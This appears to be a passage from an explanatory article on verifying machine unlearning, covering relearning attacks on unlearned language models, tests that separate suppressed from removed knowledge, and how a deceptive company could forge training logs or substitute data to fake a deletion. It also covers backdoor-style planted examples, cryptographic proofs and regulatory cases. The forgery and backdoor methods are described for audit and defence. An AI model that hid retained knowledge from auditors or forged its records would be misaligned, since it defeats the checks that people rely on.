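Company A did far worse than company B if we compare only their unlearned models. But A's test asked which drugs people with a given illness take, which any medical text teaches. B's test asked about details of particular patients' lives, which its reference model could not learn from the attack, so B fails. A's measured gap is within the 5-point limit, but with 400 questions the margin of error is about 7 points. A would need roughly 1,200 questions to be confident that the true gap is below 5 points.

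Comparison with the retrained control can also give different verdicts on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) reports attacks on image generators, each run once. After the attacks, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces.

A score below the reference's doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar, and further training then suppressed some of its rules. At the grammar's lowest level, relearning the suppressed rules took longer than learning them from scratch, because relearning first had to undo the suppression.

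*UNO* gives no relearning results for its largest image dataset because training another generator from scratch was too expensive. An operator that can't afford to train a reference model can again use questions about comparable people whose data it never had. The model's answers after the attack show how much it learned about such people in general, but the comparison is less reliable if they differ much from the people whose data was removed.

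### Limiting what the attack puts in

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep the injected information to a minimum and publish an "injection budget", though they concede that their measures of that information are rough. A limit based on bits alone would rule out most useful attacks, since five training examples of 60 tokens each already have a capacity of 4,500 bits, three times that of the string. The subject of the added text matters more than its length, since a cookbook has a far larger capacity than those examples but contains no virology.

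For memorized passages, a bit count is more useful. Feng and colleagues suggest using the *adversarial compression ratio* as a strict test:

ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it.

A high ratio is good evidence that the model supplied the passage, which is what the novelist would have to show. A low ratio is inconclusive, because the search may have missed a shorter prompt. The ratio means little with soft tokens, since a single soft token can hold a whole passage.

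Another approach is to fine-tune on text that lacks the answers. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) does this with texts of varying relevance to the forgotten subject, and its original results suggested that closely related text restores the most knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) found that the more relevant texts had also received more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter. That result was measured by word overlap with the original model's answers, which could rise merely because a damaged model had become fluent again.

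Their experiment on TOFU avoids this weakness. They unlearned ten authors, then fine-tuned the model on questions about other authors' names, in the same sentence pattern. The model began to give the forgotten authors' full names, and the researchers counted only exact matches. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors was less effective. The sentence pattern contained none of the missing names, so those names had almost certainly stayed in the weights.

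An attack that avoids the answers altogether can be too weak. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited to suppress a memorized secret. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% during 50 steps of training on background text, which looks like successful removal, but a classifier that read the model's internal activity still detected the secret perfectly.

### Training on some forgotten facts and testing on others

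*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, presents a strong attack that doesn't teach the model the answers it is tested on. The operator unlearns a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another. The evaluator then splits the facts at random, fine-tunes the unlearned model on one part, and tests it on the other. This training should restore the facts in the other part if the model has only learned to suppress facts of this kind, but not if the facts are gone.

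Their strict definition of removal requires the mutual information between the unlearned weights *U*(θ) and the answer *Y* to be zero (*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0). For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights of a model that had truly unlearned the date should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, so the score on the withheld facts serves as an estimate.

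Deeb and Roger used four datasets, mainly with Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | Contents | How the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Original training |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP without questions that share facts or test skills | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning |

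The study tested RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forgotten facts combined with normal training on other text), and training on wrong answers. Its main results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. The study applied unlearning to the facts as plain text, then trained the models on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested them on 157 others.

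On the three datasets from the original training, the unlearned models could be retrained to at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same further training, whichever unlearning method was used. Most of the knowledge was still there, even after correcting for guesses, which would lower the 88% to 81% if the original model scored 70%.

On Random Birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same attack, so these two methods left little or nothing for the attack to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

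The 31.2% result also confirms that learning some birthdays doesn't help with others. The other three datasets have no such check, because it would require a large model that had never seen the facts. The case for their independence depends on how Deeb and Roger chose the questions. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) adapts the method with a looser condition, fine-tuning on paragraphs about the unlearned concept that leave out direct answers. It treats any recovery as proof of suppression, but that conclusion needs a control because related paragraphs can still make an answer easier to guess.

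### Checking that the attack works

A test can also miss knowledge that a model still has. To check their attack for this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden knowledge. They trained only the first half of its layers on random birthdays until it scored 98%, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, although the knowledge remained in the first half. Their attack raised accuracy back to 83%. They warn that the attack might still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place.

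Small technical choices can make an attack useless. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, one common training algorithm recovered nothing from the RMU model, leaving its extraction strength at 0.035, while another raised it to 0.597 at the same learning rate. An evaluator who had tried only the first would have wrongly passed the model. Attacking the retrained reference can't reveal this error, because a useless attack leaves both models unchanged.

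A model can also look resistant to an attack because its general abilities have already collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this for some models that regained little on WMDP after an attack. An evaluator should test general ability before and after the attack, and try several training settings.

### Who needs the control

An auditor who wants to know whether the woman's posts remain in a model needs either a control or facts that nobody could guess. Otherwise the auditor may accuse a company that has removed everything, and a company that hasn't could dismiss a genuine finding by claiming that the model learned the information from the test.

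Someone worried about a dangerous ability may not need the control, because relearned knowledge is as useful as retained knowledge. They need to know how hard the ability is to obtain, including what the attacker must already know. An attack that requires the exact answer gives a would-be weapon maker nothing, and training on the forget set is a realistic threat only if outsiders can obtain those documents. The 88% result is more worrying because the attacker didn't have the withheld facts.

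Even here, the control helps a developer choose a remedy. If the attack recovers old knowledge, better unlearning or filtered training data can make the attack harder. If the reference model learns the subject just as fast as the unlearned model, removing more knowledge won't help, and the developer has to make further training harder or keep the weights private.

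## When the company doing the deletion is not trusted

Leak rates and relearning attacks help a company check whether its unlearning worked, but the woman on the patient forum may be dealing with a company that doesn't want to know. Retraining is expensive, her posts may improve the model, and a letter saying "we have deleted your data" costs almost nothing. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) and *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) both assume an operator that would rather get past the claimant's check than delete the data.

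### Careless, cost-cutting and deceptive operators

A *careless* operator means to comply but makes mistakes. It might unlearn the posts properly and then train the next model on a forgotten backup that still contains them. A *cost-cutting* operator adds a filter to the chatbot and reports that it removed the posts. Marino and colleagues wouldn't call the filter unlearning, since they reserve the word for methods that change the model's parameters.

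A *deceptive* operator also fakes evidence. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that such an operator controls the whole training process. The operator can manipulate the training data, alter the logs, and fine-tune the final model to pass the check.

| Operator | What it can show a claimant | What it can show a regulator | What it can show a court |
|---|---|---|---|
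| Careless | A sincere letter and clean answers | Genuine records, which may contain the mistake | The same records, and staff who believe them |
| Cost-cutting | Clean answers | A working filter, but no record of retraining | Tests of the chatbot, but none of the weights |
| Deceptive | Clean answers, even to questions it didn't announce | Forged logs and a model prepared for the inspection | The same evidence, and false testimony |

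The claimant sees much the same thing in every case. A regulator that can demand records can usually catch a careless or cost-cutting operator without advanced mathematics, for example by asking for the computing bill for the retraining. A court usually sees the evidence later, but it can hear staff under oath and let the other side's expert examine the weights. A deceptive operator is harder to catch, because no one can prove a deletion even with complete access to the final model.

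### Why the final model can't prove a deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, compare a trained model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. One friend asks for her bricks back. If another friend lent identical bricks that are still in the box, the builder can hand those over and leave the castle alone. A builder who is good at painting can even make other bricks look identical. Thudi and colleagues call the equivalent trick in machine learning *forging*. It works as follows:

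1. Training changes the parameters in many small steps. Each step uses a *minibatch*, a small group of examples, and applies the average of the changes calculated from each example.
2. Averages over large groups vary little. If the change from one example has variance σ², the average over *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*. The chance that this average is ε or more away from the overall mean is then at most σ²/(*b*ε²).
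3. Different minibatches therefore often produce nearly the same step. With σ = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and *b* = 1,000, a minibatch lands within ε of the mean at least 90% of the time, so two of them land within 2ε of each other at least 81% of the time.
4. The operator finds every step in its training log that used the woman's posts, and searches for a minibatch without them that would have produced nearly the same step.
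5. It writes the substitutes into the log and leaves the parameters unchanged. The log now describes a plausible way to reach exactly these parameters without her posts.

Training with her posts and training without them could have produced the same parameters, so nobody can tell from the parameters alone which one happened. Under a definition based only on parameters, the operator could therefore count as having unlearned her posts without changing the model.

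The argument assumes that training averages over minibatches, as is standard for large models, that the examples come independently from the same source, and that the operator can choose which ones to group together. It also assumes that the checker tolerates a small error when repeating a step, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The most general theorem assumes the operator can enlarge its minibatches and collect new data without limit. It shows that almost any dataset is part of a larger one that entirely different data could replace. This rules out a universal test based on parameters, but doesn't show that a particular company could forge its own log.

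The experimental evidence is modest. Thudi and colleagues used a small classifier of handwritten digits and forged individual steps rather than a complete log. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the forged steps matched the originals to within about 10⁻⁶, partly because each image contributes so little. At their learning rate of 0.01, an image's share of a step is only 0.01/1,000, or 10⁻⁵, times its gradient (the change calculated from that image). A record linking a name to a rare diagnosis would probably produce a larger gradient and be harder to hide.

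Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can make an auditable claim only about its process, namely that it used a particular algorithm designed so that outsiders can check it. This also applies to methods with a mathematical guarantee, because an (ε, δ) bound describes what a procedure does, and somebody still has to check that the operator ran it.

Despite this result, a claimant can still prove that the model retains material it was supposed to have lost. If the chatbot prints two pages of the novel word for word, the company can't defend itself by arguing that other data could have produced the same parameters, unless it can point to another source for those pages.

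### Planted examples

People can prepare to check a deletion before the model is trained. For example, a photographer can add a small pattern to some of her pictures and give them a wrong label, which is called a *backdoor*. A model trained on them learns to give that label whenever it sees the pattern. After the deletion, she shows the model 30 new pictures with the pattern. If there are ten possible labels, a model that has lost the association might give the planted one about three times by chance. The probability that it would do so 15 or more times is below one in ten million. A novelist could do something similar with an invented phrase.

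The check takes little compute and needs no access to the weights. But it has to be set up before the company collects the data, and the woman had no reason to mark her forum posts years ago. Wrong labels can also make the model slightly worse for everyone. Passing the check shows only that the planted examples have lost their effect. *Really Unlearned?* points out that the operator knows who requested the deletion and which examples they named. It can fine-tune the model until those examples look forgotten, with a fraction of the compute needed for unlearning.

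*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* proposes a check that is meant to work without data planted in advance, and to keep working if the operator later fine-tunes or shrinks the model. A third party trusted by the claimant needs access to the model, which the operator must agree to give or be forced to give.

### Training logs

An operator can also keep a log of its retraining that includes intermediate versions of the model, the examples used at each step and the settings. An auditor can then repeat some or all of the steps and check that none used the deleted data. This requires storing many copies of the model and redoing some or all of the training.

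Such logs were originally a way to prove who had trained a model. A thief who steals only the finished model would have to invent its whole training history, and small errors would build up. An operator that wants to fake a deletion already has the true history and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues compare this to repainting a few photographs in an album.

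To hide one record, the forging method tries several substitute minibatches for each training step that used it. This takes less work than honest retraining only if the operator tries fewer substitutes per step than there are minibatches in the dataset. The dataset in the paper's experiment had 60 minibatches. A large language model's dataset can have hundreds of thousands, so forging would save its operator much more work.

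Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that this forgery leaves every version of the model unchanged, so an auditor who compares the logs from before and after the deletion would see that the model had not changed. Their own forgery slightly changes each recorded version. By their formula, with minibatches of 128, hiding one record out of 50,000 takes about 1% of the work of retraining. Hiding 2% of the data takes about 93%, because nearly every minibatch then contains a deleted record, though the operator can save time by processing many steps at once.

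### Proofs of the computation

The forged logs pass only because the auditor accepts small errors. Cryptography can remove that tolerance. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an operator prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), which is designed to resist forged histories, the operator retrains without the deleted data and produces a proof covering the training steps. Trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that certifies which program it ran, is another option, but it requires the auditor to trust the manufacturer.

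Producing a cryptographic proof of training takes far more computation than the training itself, which makes the method impractical for today's largest models. Thudi and colleagues expected that even checking the training would take too much computation for ordinary users, and suggested that a trusted regulator could do it for them.

A valid proof shows that the calculation used the listed data, but not where that data came from, so the list could still include a copy of the woman's posts from another website. The operator could also provide a proof for one model and serve another, unless the auditor can link the proof to the model that customers use.

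Zhang and colleagues designed a second deception that passes even an exact check of every step. The operator retrains without the deleted images, but whenever the original training would have used one of them, it substitutes a similar image that it is allowed to keep. They tested both deceptions on small image classifiers. The table gives the results for a set of colour photographs. Its accuracy figures are F1 scores from a separate experiment that deleted 10% of the images.

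| What the operator does | Chance of passing the planted-example check | Passes an exact check of the steps | Score on the deleted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original model | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | No | 100 |
| Retrains honestly | 99.8% | Yes | 83.6 |
| Retrains with similar images | 99.7% | Yes | 82.4–83.8 |
| Forges the log | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | No | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification is "fragile", but these results support a weaker claim. None of the deceptions was fast, undetected and useful to the operator all at once. The operator that forges its log keeps everything it learned from the deleted images, but a planted-example check catches it. The operator that substitutes similar images passes both checks, but it retains about as little from the deleted images as an honest operator and takes slightly longer. The clearest exception was a set of handwritten digits, on which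 a slower version of the substitution scored 98.2, compared with 96.4 after honest retraining and 99.5 for the original model. Whether substitution is a deception at all is debatable, since the new model never trained on the deleted images.

People who planted nothing are worse off, because they have to rely on the log. An auditor could make forgery harder by having the operator commit to its dataset, then supplying the random number that determines the minibatches, so that the operator can't choose ones that suit a forgery. Thudi and colleagues doubt that restrictions on training can rule out every forgery, though they don't claim that doing so is impossible. They think auditors will also need controls on where the data came from.

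### Outside testing

Someone without access to the training process can still question the model, which is the easiest check and the only one open to most claimants. With a proper control, a leak is strong evidence against the company. Answers that show no leak are little evidence of deletion, because the company can predict the questions from the deletion request, and it may recognise the auditor's account and answer from a different model.

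Auditors can make their tests harder to recognize by using ordinary customer accounts and mixing in questions about people who never requested deletion. They should also ask for the weights and try to recover the material with further training, which would expose a cost-cutting operator. To check that these weights are the ones in use, auditors can ask the public chatbot and their copy the same unannounced questions.

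### Orders to destroy models

Authorities sometimes demand that a company delete the whole model, which avoids the question of whether unlearning worked. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete photos it had used without proper consent. According to the World Privacy Forum, Everalbum also had to delete "face embeddings" (numerical descriptions of the faces) and the models it had developed with the photos. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to give up what it had gained through deception.

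Such an order needs evidence that no copy survives, but it doesn't need a leak rate or retrained reference. A 2026 case shows how weak that evidence can be. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without telling the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, on 30 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the order prohibits them from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data. The order imposes no fine, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

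PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), citing a document seen by Reuters, reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, Clarifai told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The Next Web adds that it is unknown whether the models survive elsewhere, for example through licences or in other models derived from them. Neither report mentions an outside inspection. Clarifai may have deleted everything, but the public has only the company's own statements as evidence.

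Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, argue that regulators should match the remedy to the violation, with targeted unlearning in some cases and destroying the whole model in others. They consider filters adequate for everyday safety, but recommend exact or certified methods for legally significant requests because these leave a record that a company can defend in an audit. Such a record is useful when the operator is careless, since keeping it may reveal the mistake. A deceptive operator could forge the record, so the regulator would still have to check it.

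A regulator can also act against a company's false claim of deletion instead of against the model. In August 2026, according to an FTC (2026) press release, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 over allegations that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service. The case did not involve unlearning, but a company that installs a filter and advertises removal might face a similar complaint. Internal emails could then prove that the company's claim was false, even though the model's parameters can't.

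### Can a company take a song back out?

*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) describes AI developers reassuring musicians that a song can always be removed later. The most ambitious claims come from Hirundo, an Israeli company that sells unlearning software. It told the UN's intellectual property agency that its product removes data from trained models at "a fraction of the cost of retraining", with "deep removal" and no collateral damage. Global News' *The scramble is on to help unscramble the mess* reports that Hirundo is working with AI developers to remove specific copyrighted works.

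None of these accounts gives test results for a song. In *Machine unlearning*, an interview with Hirundo's Ben Luria, Koetsier credits the company with halving false statements, reducing bias and blocking most attempts to hijack a model through its prompts. A model's behaviour can improve in these ways without the model losing a particular recording, so these results don't show whether Hirundo's method works on music.

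Published research on music is also at an early stage. *No Encore*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, reports preliminary results from what it calls the first application of unlearning to a text-to-music model. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid*, written for musicians in August 2026, acknowledges that some methods can reduce a model's reliance on particular data, but says no widely accepted method can guarantee the complete removal of one recording from the largest music models.

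Tools that trace a song's influence don't remove it, though the two kinds of tool are easy to confuse. Musical AI, another company in the Global News article, says it can calculate what percentage of an output comes from each work in the training data, and that this helps artists take down uses of their music. Complete Music Update (2026) describes a similar tool from Sony, meant to work with or without the AI developer's cooperation, and warns that press reports have made it sound more certain than it is. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses unlearning itself to find which recordings contributed most to an output. This method could help a musician prove a claim, but it leaves the recording's influence in the deployed model. Forging also limits attribution, because if different recordings could have produced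 the same training steps, then, as Thudi and colleagues argue, nobody can attribute a result to particular recordings without further assumptions about the training.

A convincing demonstration would be fairly simple. An independent auditor would choose songs that the original model can demonstrably reproduce, have the vendor unlearn them, and attack both the resulting weights and a model that never trained on those songs. Until a vendor passes such a test, a musician is safer negotiating before training. Chris Castle, who runs a research hub on machine unlearning for musicians, warns in Houghton's article that a promise to leave works out of future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them. (Castle campaigns for musicians, who benefit if developers have to pay in advance.)

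A company that replaces a model instead of unlearning data from it still needs to prove what the new model was trained on. In September 2026 the music generator Suno launched its v6 models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG and Believe. Suno said it would retire its earlier models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Nine days later, Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the two labels had filed a new lawsuit, alleging that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Suno can't answer that allegation by retiring the old models, but it could with reliable records of v6's training data.
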